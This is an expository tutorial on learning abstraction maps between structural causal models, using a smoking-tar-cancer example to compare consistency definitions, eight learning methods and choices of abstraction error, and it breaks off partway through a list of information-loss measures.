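# Learning abstraction maps between causal models from data

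## What an abstraction map between two causal models is

Causal abstraction is the study of how two causal models can describe the same system at different levels of detail. One model might describe a litre of gas as some 10²² moving molecules, and another as a temperature and a pressure. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses the gas to explain when two such models agree. If someone heats the container, reasoning directly about temperature and pressure should give the same answer as tracking every molecule and then calculating the temperature and pressure. An abstraction map is the function used for that final calculation, which takes a state of the detailed model and returns the corresponding state of the coarse one.

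The map for a gas comes from statistical physics. For other systems, people often have two models and no agreed way to translate between them. The main definitions of causal abstraction, published between 2017 and 2020, take the map as given. Most methods for estimating it date from 2022 or later.

### Models and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of a set of variables, a function for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution over the noise terms. The noise terms represent everything the model leaves out. The model generates a record, such as one patient's data, by drawing the noise terms and then evaluating the functions for causes before those for their effects. Repeating this many times gives the observational distribution, which describes the system when nobody interferes with it. This procedure requires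 that no variable cause itself, even indirectly. Most of the learning papers assume this, though Rubenstein and colleagues also allow feedback loops.

Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, describe two laboratories that study lung cancer. One records whether each patient smokes (S), has tar deposits in the lungs (T) and develops cancer (C). The other ignores tar. Let the first laboratory's model be a chain in which smoking causes tar and tar causes cancer, with every variable either 0 or 1 and with these invented probabilities:

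- P(T=1 | S=0) = 0.2 and P(T=1 | S=1) = 0.8
- P(C=1 | T=0) = 0.1 and P(C=1 | T=1) = 0.6

We could write the rule for tar as a function with noise by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and setting T = 1 if the number is below 0.2 for a non-smoker or below 0.8 for a smoker.

An intervention forces chosen variables to take fixed values. To carry out do(S = 1), we replace the function that normally decides who smokes with the constant 1, and leave every other function and all the noise unchanged. This is different from looking only at people who happen to smoke. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, use a variant of the example in which environmental stress causes both smoking and cancer. In that variant, people who happen to smoke differ in stress from a population in which everybody is made to smoke. In the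 tar chain, nothing outside the chain affects both S and C, so intervening and observing give the same cancer rate.

Each intervention produces its own distribution over the variables, the interventional distribution. For the tar chain, multiplying the probabilities along the chain gives:

| T | C | under do(S=0) | under do(S=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
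| 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

Adding the two rows with cancer gives P(C=1 | do(S=0)) = 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20 and P(C=1 | do(S=1)) = 0.02 + 0.48 = 0.50. Once its parameters are fixed, an ordinary statistical model gives a single distribution, but an SCM gives one for each intervention. An abstraction has to get all of these distributions right.

### Two routes to the same answer

The second laboratory's model has only smoking S′ and cancer C′, with an arrow from S′ to C′. The natural abstraction map drops the tar variable, so τ(s, t, c) = (s, c). Applying τ to low-level states drawn from a distribution P gives a distribution over high-level states, called the pushforward and written τ#P. The probability of a high-level state is the total probability of all the low-level states that τ sends to it. Under do(S = 1), for instance, the state (S′ = 1, C′ = 1) has probability 0.50, the sum of 0.02 from patients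 without tar and 0.48 from patients with it.

Under this map, the high-level model must give cancer a probability of 0.20 under do(S′ = 0) and 0.50 under do(S′ = 1). When nobody intervenes, it must have the same share of smokers as the low-level model. A two-variable model that gives probabilities of 0.20 and 0.40 would understate the risk of cancer under do(S′ = 1), even if it looks sensible on its own.

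We can picture the requirement as a square with the untouched low-level model at the top left. Moving right means intervening, and moving down means abstracting. The top right corner is therefore the low-level model under do(S = 1), the bottom left is the untouched high-level model, and the bottom right is the high-level model under do(S′ = 1). Two routes lead from the top left to the bottom right. The first makes everybody smoke in the three-variable model, which gives the last column of the table, and then drops the tar. The second drops the tar and then makes everybody smoke in the two-variable model. If both routes end in the same distribution for every allowed intervention, the map has interventional consistency (mathematicians say the square commutes). Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*, draw the same square with a dotted line between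 the two end results. The abstraction error is the distance between those results, which can be measured in several ways.

A lot hangs on the word "allowed". Suppose someone could deposit tar in the lungs directly. Under do(T = 1) the probability of cancer is 0.6 for smokers and non-smokers alike, and nobody's smoking changes. In a population with both kinds of people, no intervention on the two-variable model matches this. Doing nothing gives 0.20 and 0.50. Fixing S′ makes everybody smoke or nobody, and fixing C′ gives everybody cancer or nobody. The square can't close. Rubenstein and colleagues prove the reassuring half of this in general: in a model without feedback loops, one can drop a variable with no error at all if no allowed intervention touches it. (The proof needs a definition of SCM that permits correlated noise, because dropping a shared cause such as stress generally leaves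 the noise terms of its effects dependent on each other.)

Total cholesterol is a real example from medicine of a square that doesn't close. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but higher cholesterol raised the risk in some diet trials and lowered it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, and Rubenstein and colleagues report a consensus that LDL does harm and HDL protects. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, point out that replacing LDL and HDL with their total can introduce much less error if doctors prescribe only a narrow set of diets with comparable effects on the two than if any diet is possible.

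### Two definitions of the map

Rubenstein and colleagues turned the two routes into a definition. Alongside τ it has an intervention map ω, which pairs each allowed low-level intervention with a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact τ-ω transformation of the low-level model when

τ#P(low, ι) = P(high, ω(ι)) for every allowed intervention ι.

Here P(low, ι) is the low-level distribution under ι, P(high, ω(ι)) is the high-level distribution under the paired intervention, and doing nothing counts as an intervention. In the smoking example, ω maps do(S = 0) to do(S′ = 0), do(S = 1) to do(S′ = 1), and doing nothing to doing nothing.

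Spelling out ω matters because a high-level intervention is often ambiguous until somebody carries it out. In an example from Rischel and Weichwald, a model of a room contains an intervention that sets the thermometer's reading. Someone could do this by holding a lighter next to the thermometer or by taping down the needle, so the modeller has to say which physical actions the intervention covers.

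The definition requires every high-level intervention to have at least one low-level counterpart. It also requires ω to preserve order, meaning that if one low-level intervention extends another by fixing further variables, the same must hold between their high-level images. Without the second condition, the definition would allow some strange pairings. For example, if two low-level variables always cancel, X₂ = −X₁, and the high-level variable is their sum, then the sum is 0 without any intervention. The equation is therefore satisfied even if ω pairs "do nothing" at the low level with "set the sum to 0" at the high level. Someone reading the high-level model would wrongly conclude that there had been an intervention on the system.

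Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that the definition is still far too permissive. Any two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other if the only intervention allowed is doing nothing, each model puts all its probability on a single setting of the noise, and τ in each direction maps every state to the other model's one outcome. With few interventions and little variation in the noise, the equation hardly constrains anything. This seems to matter even more for learning than for definitions, since a learner usually has only a few interventions to work with.

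To fix this, they define a series of stricter notions, the last of which is constructive abstraction. It requires that the low-level variables can be split into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus possibly a leftover group that the high-level model leaves out. Each high-level variable then depends only on its own group. In their example, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, two campaign advertisements affect all members of a group in the same way, and the high-level model keeps only each group's tally. No such split exists for a falling object whose high-level variables are kinetic energy, ½mv², and potential energy, 9.81mh, because both depend on the mass.

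The smoking example splits the variables as a constructive abstraction requires, with S and C each in their own group and T left over. But it doesn't meet Beckers and Halpern's exact definition, because they derive ω from τ and require consistency under every low-level intervention that has an image. Their rule maps do(T = 1) to "do nothing", yet do(T = 1) changes the cancer rate. If interventions on tar are excluded, the example behaves as a constructive abstraction should. This looser reading, which requires separate groups and consistency over a stated list of interventions, is the practical one for learning.

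Eigil Rischel's definition of 2020 has the groups built in. It covers models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and Zennaro and colleagues restate it as a triple:

- The relevant variables, R, are the low-level variables that the high-level model takes into account. Here they are S and C.
- The variable map, a, assigns each relevant variable to a high-level variable: S to S′ and C to C′.
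- The value maps, α, translate values. There is one for each high-level variable, and it takes the joint values of that variable's group to values of the variable itself. Here both send 0 to 0 and 1 to 1.

The variable map and the value maps must cover every high-level variable and value. The consistency test intervenes on the low-level variables that correspond to some high-level variables, then computes the effect on other high-level variables in two ways. One runs the low-level model and maps the result to the high level, and the other maps the intervention to the high level and runs the high-level model. The abstraction is consistent if the two results agree, a condition that *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) calls L₂-consistency. The test intervenes only on relevant variables, which excludes do(T = 1) because T is not one of them.

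The value maps in Rischel's definition combine into a single τ that ignores the irrelevant variables. Together with the variable map, they also determine ω for interventions that set whole groups of variables at once. A τ-ω map can't always be converted back into Rischel's triple, because τ may mix variables, as in the energy example. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) describes this as a difference in layers, since the τ-ω map works only on outcomes, while Rischel's triple also specifies which variables map to which.

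### Why learn the map

Suppose the second laboratory has lost its codebook, and nobody remembers whether S′ = 1 means smoker or non-smoker, or whether C′ = 1 means cancer or no cancer. There are four possible pairs of value maps. The square closes if both codes kept their meaning. If only the smoking code was reversed, do(S = 0) gives a cancer probability of 0.20 by the low-level route and 0.50 by the high-level one. The two routes also disagree for the remaining two pairs, so the interventional results are enough to recover the translation. This is a small example of the learning problem. Real problems have more values, more variables and noisy samples, and there may be no choice of value maps that fits exactly.

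Zennaro and colleagues consider two such laboratories. Each knows its own model, and they agree on which variables correspond, but neither can tell how its experimental results relate to the other's. With a map, they could pool their data, which is most useful when each sample is expensive, as in battery manufacturing, the application Zennaro and colleagues study.

Another reason to relate causal models at different levels is to let a surrogate model stand in for a simulator that takes much more computation to run. Felekis and colleagues list such emulation among the uses of these relations. If people are to use the surrogate to decide which settings to change, it has to respond to those changes as the simulator does, and checking this requires a map between the two.

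A neural network can also serve as the low-level model, since it is a large set of variables computed from one another. The high-level model is then a hypothesis about the algorithm the network carries out. The Alignment Forum post *but where do the variables of my causal model come from* raises the question of which network weights to edit, and how, given an intervention on a high-level variable. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) notes that the concepts one wants to intervene on do not generally coincide with single neurons or sets of neurons. A map that groups neurons may therefore be the wrong kind unless one first changes the coordinates.

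Abstraction learning differs from causal representation learning, which starts from unstructured data, such as images, and tries to discover variables suitable for a causal model. In the basic form of abstraction learning, both sets of variables are given, and the task is to learn the correspondence between them. Zennaro and colleagues suggest that representation learning could be a preliminary step, since it might produce one of the models that the map later connects. In an intermediate problem, only the low-level model is given, and the learner must construct the high-level model along with the map. In their 2022 paper, Zennaro and colleagues show that consistency alone is a poor guide for this problem, because a high-level model with a single variable that takes only one value is consistent with any low-level model under every intervention but contains no information.

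## Take stock of what is known and what must be learned

The lost codebook problem was easy because the laboratories still had both models and knew which variables corresponded. Real projects start with less information, and what is missing differs between projects, so two people who both want to "learn the abstraction" may need quite different methods.

### A hierarchy of learning problems

In their 2022 paper, Zennaro and colleagues sort these problems by what the learner already has. They use Rischel's triple of relevant variables, variable map and value maps, and list seven cases:

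- Assessment: the learner has both models and the whole map, and only measures how well they fit together.
- Completion: some or all of the value maps are missing.
- Abstraction design: the learner has the two models but no part of the map.
- Abstraction and mechanism design: the low-level model is complete, but the high-level model is only a list of variables and their possible values. The learner has to find its mechanisms as well as the map.
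- Abstraction and granularity design: the learner must also decide how many values each high-level variable can take.
- Abstracted model design: the learner has only the low-level model.
- Inverse abstracted model design: the learner has only the high-level model and looks for a low-level one.

The tar example shows how fast the search grows. The codebook problem is a completion problem with four candidates. If the variable map is missing too, each of S, T and C can go to S′, go to C′ or drop out, and 12 of the 27 combinations cover both high-level variables. Six of these drop one variable and allow four pairs of value maps each. The other six put two variables into one group. There are 14 ways to code that group's four joint values as 0 or 1 while using both, so each allows 28 pairs. The total is 6 × 4 + 6 × 28 = 192 candidates. A computer can still try them all, as Zennaro and colleagues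 do for their own three-variable example, but this soon becomes impossible as models grow.

Letting the learner design the high-level mechanisms can hide mistakes in how it maps the variables. Suppose a learner maps tar, rather than cancer, to C′. If the high-level model is fixed and gives C′ = 1 a probability of 0.20 under do(S′ = 0) and 0.50 under do(S′ = 1), the mistake is detectable because the probabilities for tar are 0.2 and 0.8. If the learner may choose the mechanism, it can use 0.2 and 0.8 instead, and the square commutes. The learned model then describes smoking and tar correctly but has the wrong label on one variable. If the learner may also choose the number of values, even the empty model with a single value is a perfect solution, and Zennaro and colleagues propose a penalty for lost information to discourage it.

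The inverse problem is useful for testing. In *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024) solve a version in which the map is also given. Their algorithm samples linear low-level models that fit a chosen high-level model and a chosen map τ, and they use these models to generate test cases with a known right answer.

The hierarchy's seven cases remove knowledge in one fixed order and leave out some common situations. For example, people who build a surrogate for a simulator often know τ, since they know which totals and averages they care about, but don't yet have the high-level mechanisms. The hierarchy also assumes that whatever the learner has is exact, whereas most people have samples.

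### What each item costs

Someone who knows both SCMs in full can calculate any interventional distribution without running an experiment. D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, review the assumptions of earlier methods and note that such complete knowledge is rare in practice. Low-level models that are simulators are an exception, because their code specifies every mechanism. For example, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, write a simulated epidemic as an SCM whose variables include the health of every person at every time step. Even then, the practical way to estimate the distributions is to run the simulator many times, and a single run can take a lot of computation.

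A causal graph shows which variables directly affect which, but not the functions or the noise. Experts can supply it, or an algorithm can infer it from data. It is useful mainly because it links the distributions under different interventions. If half of the first laboratory's patients smoke, the state (S = 1, T = 1, C = 1) has an observational probability of 0.24. Nothing in the graph causes S, so dividing by P(S = 1) = 0.5 gives 0.48, the probability of the same state under do(S = 1). COTA, the optimal transport method of Felekis and colleagues, uses relations of this kind to connect its estimates for different interventions. Without the graph, each interventional dataset has to be treated separately. The calculation fails if an unrecorded factor such as stress affects both smoking and cancer, and COTA assumes there are no such factors.

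The variable map is often the easiest part to establish. In an example from D'Acunto and colleagues, the variables of a detailed brain model are small regions, those of a coarse model are lobes, and anatomy determines which region belongs to which lobe. Knowing this can greatly reduce how much must be estimated. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, test their method, DiRoCA, on a simulation of lung cancer diagnosis with six low-level and three high-level variables. A linear map between them is a matrix with 18 entries. If each low-level variable belongs to one known high-level variable, only six of those entries can differ from zero.

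Interventional data can be the most expensive data to collect, and sometimes it is impossible to collect. For example, no laboratory can order people to smoke. In a simulation, an intervention takes only computing time. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) samples from a simulation under many shift interventions, which add an amount to a variable's usual value instead of fixing it. It needs no high-level data because it constructs the high-level model. COTA and DiRoCA connect two existing systems, so they need interventional samples from both.

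Without interventional data, a map can fit all the observational data and still wrongly predict the effects of interventions. Dyer and colleagues found that surrogates trained only on observational runs can mispredict the effects of policies and lead policymakers to choose worse ones. D'Acunto and colleagues, whose method uses no interventional data, acknowledge that their best-fitting map isn't unique. In their Gaussian setting, where all variables have mean zero, a linear map and its negative fit equally well, so the data don't determine whether a high value at one level corresponds to a high or a low value at the other.

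Paired samples make the problem much easier. Suppose one patient visits both laboratories. The first records a smoker without cancer (S = 1, C = 0), and the second records S′ = 0 and C′ = 1. From this one patient, we learn that both codes must be reversed. With continuous variables and a linear map, learning τ from pairs is an ordinary regression. Massidda and colleagues do this in Abs-LiNGAM, which combines a small paired dataset with a large low-level one. In their simulations, the method worked well once the number of pairs approached the number of low-level variables. Collecting pairs requires coordination because the same units have to be measured at both levels, which two laboratories can't arrange after finishing their studies. Without pairs, the learner has only two separate distributions to match.

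### The intervention map carries much of the alignment

Papers on abstraction learning, including COTA and DiRoCA, tend to list ω as an input alongside the graphs and the data. In the codebook problem, knowing ω determines the smoking code, so only the cancer code must be learned from data. For example, suppose ω maps do(S = 1) to do(S′ = 1) and do(S = 0) to do(S′ = 0). Every patient has S = 1 under the low-level intervention and S′ = 1 under the corresponding high-level one, so τ must map 1 to 1.

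The same holds more generally when the variable map is known. If the allowed interventions set a high-level variable's whole group to every possible combination of values, and ω pairs each intervention with a value of that variable, then ω already contains the variable's value map. The data can only add information about variables that nobody intervenes on, usually the outcomes. COTA relies on ω even more, because Felekis and colleagues also use it to build the cost of moving probability between states. A good result from such a method partly reflects the quality of ω.

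A wrong ω may or may not produce a detectable error. Suppose both codes keep their meaning, but ω pairs do(S = 0) with do(S′ = 1) and do(S = 1) with do(S′ = 0). In the tar example, the predicted cancer rates are then off by 0.30 under either cancer code, which is a clear warning. But if the true rates were 0.3 for non-smokers and 0.7 for smokers, and half the population smoked, a map that reverses both codes would fit perfectly under the same wrong ω. One test of DiRoCA addresses this risk by reassigning some low-level interventions to the wrong high-level ones.

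Some methods do not require the user to supply ω, the pairing of interventions. It follows from the variable map and the value maps in the joint gradient method of Zennaro and colleagues (2023), and from τ in Abs-LiNGAM. Dyer and colleagues fix τ and learn ω. They model a lockdown by setting the simulator's infection parameter to zero for a period. A surrogate may have no parameter with the same meaning, so they learn which of its settings has the matching effect. Kekić and colleagues learn τ and ω together, except for the part of τ that computes the outcome they want to explain.

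### Eight methods compared

Distributed alignment search, the last method in the table, comes from work on neural networks. In that field, according to *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026), an expert usually proposes a high-level model and then tests whether the network implements it. Massidda and colleagues accordingly count the search among the methods that require both models. In the table, samples from the two levels are separate datasets unless marked "paired".

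| Method | Assumed | Learned | Type of map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint gradient learning | Both SCMs in full, with finitely many values; relevant variables; variable map | Value maps | Discrete |
| COTA | Both graphs; no hidden common causes; ω; observational and interventional samples from both levels | τ, as probabilities of high-level states for each low-level state | Discrete, with uncertainty |
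| Abs-LiNGAM | Linear models with non-Gaussian noise; no hidden common causes; many low-level samples and a few paired ones; no interventions | τ and both causal models | Linear |
| Semantic embedding | Observational distributions at both levels, Gaussian in the worked-out case; at least part of the variable map | τ | Linear in the worked-out case |
| DiRoCA | Both graphs; additive noise; mechanisms, known or estimated; ω; observational and interventional samples from both levels | τ, fitted to the worst case within a range of noise distributions | Linear |
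| Interventionally consistent surrogates | τ; a simulator that can run interventions; a family of candidate surrogates | ω and the surrogate's parameters | Any τ the user chooses; ω can be nonlinear |
| Targeted causal reduction | An outcome and the formula for it; a high-level graph in which separate causes affect that outcome; low-level samples under shift interventions | The rest of τ, ω and the high-level mechanisms | Linear |
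| Distributed alignment search | A network open to intervention; a proposed high-level model | Which directions in the network's internal states match which high-level variables | Linear (a rotation) |

Five of the eight methods learn linear maps, but the models they map between need not be linear. DiRoCA, for example, also handles models with nonlinear mechanisms. D'Acunto and colleagues state their general problem without any of the five assumptions they criticise in earlier work, which are complete models, known graphs, interventional data, functional forms such as linearity, and paired samples. Their algorithms, however, reintroduce some of the restriction because they are designed for linear maps between Gaussian distributions. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) addresses the nonlinear case of targeted causal reduction, with a single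 high-level cause.

Felekis and colleagues point out that the earlier methods also assume the noise distribution stays the same as when the map was learned. A map fitted to one hospital's patients may therefore fail at another hospital, even if every mechanism is the same. DiRoCA is the only method in the table designed to handle changes in the noise distribution.

### From data to a method

The questions below run roughly from special situations to general ones, and the first "yes" gives the method to try.

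1. Is the low-level system a neural network, and does somebody have a high-level model to test? Use distributed alignment search. If nobody has a proposal, the method of Saulus and colleagues learns a high-level model from low-level data alone, on the assumption that a small number of factors carry the influences between the low-level variables.
2. Is there a simulator but no high-level model yet? If the aim is a cheap replacement and the quantities of interest are known, fix τ and train an interventionally consistent surrogate. If the aim is to explain one outcome, use targeted causal reduction.
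3. Are both models known in full, with finitely many values per variable? Use joint gradient learning if the variable map is known. If it isn't, and the models are tiny, try every map. Fully known models with continuous variables can generate their own samples for step 5.
4. Can anyone measure the same units at both levels? Even a few dozen pairs may be enough for a small system. If a linear map is plausible, fit it by regression. The further steps of Abs-LiNGAM, which recover the causal graphs, also need non-Gaussian noise.
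5. Are there interventional samples from both levels, along with both graphs? Write down ω and the reason for each pairing before fitting anything. Then use COTA for discrete states, or DiRoCA if a linear map is plausible, especially if the noise is likely to change.
6. Are there only separate observational datasets? Use semantic embedding with as much of the variable map as experts can supply, and treat the result as a hypothesis until somebody tests it with an intervention. If no part of the variable map is available either, none of the eight methods applies, and a few paired measurements would probably help more than a larger sample of the same kind.

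## Choose the abstraction error to minimise

The abstraction error began as a way to grade a finished map. To turn the grade into a training loss, we leave τ open and search for the map with the smallest error. Most of the losses in use are versions of

L(τ) = Agg over ι of D(τ#P(low, ι), P(high, ω(ι))).

For each allowed intervention ι, D measures the distance between the mapped low-level distribution and the high-level one. Agg combines these distances into a single number. If an exact map exists, the choice of D and Agg hardly affects where the minimum lies, as long as D is zero only for identical distributions and Agg counts every intervention. But usually no exact map exists, or the search stops before finding it, and then D and Agg determine which inexact map the learner returns.

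### How the aggregate ranks wrong maps

In the codebook problem, the learner can keep or swap each of the two codes. Let D be the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Cancer is a yes-or-no outcome, so D is the absolute difference between the two cancer rates. As before, the smoking code determines ω.

| Map | Error under do(S=0) | Error under do(S=1) | Worst case | Average |
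|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap S | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Swap C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Swap both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Under do(S = 0), 80% of people have no cancer, so the map that swaps the values of C gives C′ = 1 a probability of 0.80, compared with 0.20 in the high-level model. Under do(S = 1), the cancer rate is 0.50, so the swap changes nothing. This map's worst-case error is therefore twice that of the other two wrong maps, but all three have the same average error.

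With a weighted average, the ranking of the maps depends on the weights. If do(S = 0) has weight w and do(S = 1) has weight 1 − w, swapping C has an error of 0.6w, while the other two wrong maps stay at 0.3. If laboratories only ever made people smoke, w = 0 and swapping C has zero error.

In COTA, Felekis and colleagues weight all interventions equally by default and let the modeller change this. In their joint gradient method, Zennaro and colleagues multiply each intervention's error by a weight and take the largest result. They suggest weights proportional to the amount of data for each intervention, on the assumption that people collect more data on the interventions that matter more. It seems at least as likely that they collect more on the interventions that are cheap.

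The worst-case error over interventions is the natural choice when you don't know which intervention a user will ask about. It is harder to optimise than the average because only the intervention with the largest error contributes to the gradient, and the gradient jumps whenever a different intervention has the largest error. When errors are estimated from samples, the largest may also belong to whichever intervention has the least data. In DiRoCA, Felekis and colleagues average over interventions to keep computation practical, and take the worst case over noise distributions instead. COTA and the methods of Dyer and colleagues and Kekić and colleagues also average over interventions. A reasonable compromise is to train on the average and report the worst case as well.

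The choice of interventions matters as much as how their errors are combined. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) looked for a map between a detailed lung cancer model and a small one, to study how changing the environment affects cancer. The small model gave cancer probabilities of 0.445, 0.555 and 0.655 for the three settings of the environment. They first chose the map with the smallest worst-case error over every intervention that has a causal effect on the outcome. With this map, the detailed model's probabilities differed from the small model's by 0.22 to 0.28. When they considered only interventions on a variable's direct causes, the differences were only 0.12 to 0.18, because the map no longer had to accommodate interventions that were irrelevant to this application.

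Shorter lists also take much less computation. If we test every pair of non-overlapping sets of high-level variables, intervening on one and measuring the other, ten variables give 57,002 pairs. The direct-cause list has about ten pairs.

The list can also include "do nothing". Rubenstein and colleagues include it, while Zennaro and colleagues leave it out of their standard lists. Leaving it out makes the error less sensitive to differences unrelated to mechanisms. For example, if two laboratories' models have the same effect of smoking on cancer but different shares of smokers among the patients, the error between them is then zero.

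### Four ways to measure the distance

Rischel and Weichwald explain the Jensen-Shannon divergence through a coin toss. The coin toss determines which of two distributions we draw from, and we see the draw but not the coin. The divergence is the information, in bits, that the draw gives us about the coin. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same outcome. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence.

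Taking the square root of the divergence can change the ranking. Of the three wrong maps in the table, swapping C is slightly the best by average Jensen-Shannon distance (0.264, against 0.270 for both swapping S and swapping both) but clearly the worst by average divergence (0.139, against 0.073 for the other two).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the log ratio of an outcome's probabilities under two distributions, averaged over draws from the first. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. Rischel and Weichwald accept this asymmetry because predicting one distribution when another is true may be worse than the opposite mistake. But the divergence is hard to use in practice because it is infinite whenever an outcome is possible under the first distribution and impossible under the second.

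Interventions on continuous variables routinely produce this situation because they fix values exactly. Suppose the high-level intervention sets a variable to 2, and the current linear map sends the corresponding low-level setting to 1.9. The two distributions don't overlap, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite and the Jensen-Shannon distance is 1. Both values would be unchanged if the map sent the setting to −50, so neither measure gives a gradient that points towards 2. Raw samples of continuous variables cause the same problem, since two finite samples almost never share a value. The usual solution is to fit a density to each sample first.

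In discrete models, the Jensen-Shannon distance works better. During training, the joint gradient method maps each low-level state to several high-level values with some probability, which makes the distributions overlap. The distance still has a kink at zero error, as an absolute value does, so a gradient method with a fixed step size tends to overshoot there. Training on the divergence removes the kink but changes the ranking as described above.

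The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example with the fixed value, it is 0.1 for the map that gives 1.9 and 52 for the map that gives −50, so gradient descent on it does lead to 2. It requires a distance between high-level states, and each evaluation generally requires solving a transport problem. For Gaussian distributions there is a formula, but it includes a term that isn't smooth, and DiRoCA minimises an upper bound on that term instead.

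Researchers disagree about the need for a distance between states. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, think the choice of distance should depend on the application. For example, a researcher who doesn't care if a model gets people's height wrong can give height a weight of zero. Rischel and Weichwald object that this requires people to say how much each high-level variable matters when they have only just invented those variables. They add that someone who knows the task well enough to answer could skip the reference model and judge the abstraction by the actions it recommends. Their objection is strongest when the learner also designs the high-level model. If both models already exist and their variables have units, as in a battery factory, choosing a distance is much less arbitrary.

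The error that takes the least compute is the squared difference between matched samples. To calculate it, you put the mapped low-level samples and the high-level samples in rows, subtract one set from the other, and sum the squares. With true pairs, minimising this error is ordinary regression. DiRoCA uses this error even without true pairs. It estimates the noise in each dataset once, reuses the same noise rows to generate data for every intervention, and compares the results row by row. Felekis and colleagues say they do this to avoid repeatedly solving transport problems, and that they are not claiming two matched rows describe the same unit.

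The device can bias the map towards zero. Suppose an outcome has mean d under one intervention and −d under another, at both levels, with independent noise of variance 1 at each level. The right map is y = x. But among maps of the form y = tx, the average squared difference is (t − 1)²d² + t² + 1, which is smallest at t = d²/(d² + 1), or 0.5 for d = 1 and 0.9 for d = 3. The bias is small only if the interventions move the outcome much more than the noise does. The Wasserstein distance has no bias here, since it is zero at t = 1.

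### Where the error comes from

Beckers and colleagues introduced the error for abstractions that hold only approximately. Their running example is a coarse climate model of El Niño, which replaces detailed maps of wind and sea temperature with one variable for each. For a single setting of the noise, they follow both routes and measure the distance between the two high-level states. For probabilistic models, they average this distance over the noise and take the worst case over interventions. For people who worry mainly about serious mistakes, they replace the average distance with the probability that the distance exceeds a threshold.

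The error that Beckers and colleagues use is stricter than L(τ) because it compares individual cases. They match each low-level noise setting with a high-level one, choose the matching that gives the smallest error, and keep it for every intervention. Suppose a fair coin decides the low-level outcome under every intervention. A fair coin also decides the high-level outcome, but do(X′ = 1) reverses the result. Every intervention gives both outcomes a probability of 0.5 at both levels, so L(τ) = 0. Yet if we match the coins so that the outcomes agree under do(X = 0), they disagree in every case under do(X = 1). If a disagreement counts as a distance of 1, their error is 1.

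The learning papers dropped this case-by-case comparison, which isn't possible with separate datasets anyway. As Zennaro and colleagues point out in their paper on information loss, a low error then means that the same proportion of patients go for further tests in both models, but not necessarily the same patients.

Beckers and colleagues also deal with high-level interventions that have many low-level implementations. Setting a room to 70°F could in principle mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan makes that very unlikely. They therefore assign a probability to each implementation and average the error over them. Rischel and Weichwald use such probabilities too, but they mix the outcomes before comparing them with the high-level model's prediction. Suppose two diets raise total cholesterol equally, doctors prescribe them equally often, and the risk of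 heart disease is 0.1 on one and 0.5 on the other. A high-level model that predicts 0.3 has no error if we mix first, but is off by 0.2 for each diet if we compare first. Mixing first suits a health ministry that wants to know the total number of cases, but a patient on one of the diets should want the error from comparing first.

### How errors add up

People often simplify a model in stages. Rischel and Weichwald show that when error is measured with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, two stages with small errors can produce a large total error. In their example, two air conditioners with 100 settings each affect the temperature of a room. The first stage removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the second removes the influence of the other. With both set to 100, the stages have divergences of 0.22 and 0.39, but the divergence between the original and final models is 1.52. The original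 model predicts a temperature above the lowest value in 39% of cases, and the final model does so in 0.01%. Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the total error can be arbitrarily large even when the error of each stage is arbitrarily small.

With the worst-case Jensen-Shannon distance, the error of the combined map is never more than the sum of the errors of its steps. For the air conditioners, the steps have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, which sum to 0.42, and the combined map has an error of 0.37. The proof requires that the distance satisfies the triangle inequality and that applying the same map to two distributions never increases the distance between them.

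The Wasserstein distance can fail the second condition, because a map may stretch the distances between states. Beckers and colleagues find the same problem when the low-level model is itself an approximation. If its error is at most α, and the high-level model abstracts it exactly, then the high-level model's error relative to the true system is at most kα, where k is the largest factor by which τ magnifies the error. For example, suppose a simulator of 1,000 people is wrong by 0.01 for each person, always in the same direction. A map that averages over the people keeps the error at 0.01, while a map that sums over them raises it to 10. Anyone who estimates the low-level model from data and then learns a map from it should therefore check how much τ magnifies the estimation error.

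### Low error can hide lost information

The empty model with a single value has no error, so the error alone can't detect lost information. Zennaro and colleagues tentatively proposed a penalty in 2022, then replaced it in their paper on information loss with a family of measures, all built from the same square.

To define them, they need a way back down. Given a high-level value, they spread the probability evenly over all the low-level values that map to it. This allows four comparisons:

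- Interventional consistency, the usual error, starts from a low-level intervention and compares the outcomes at the high level.
- Interventional information loss also starts from a low-level intervention, but translates the high-level answer back down and compares the outcomes at the low level.
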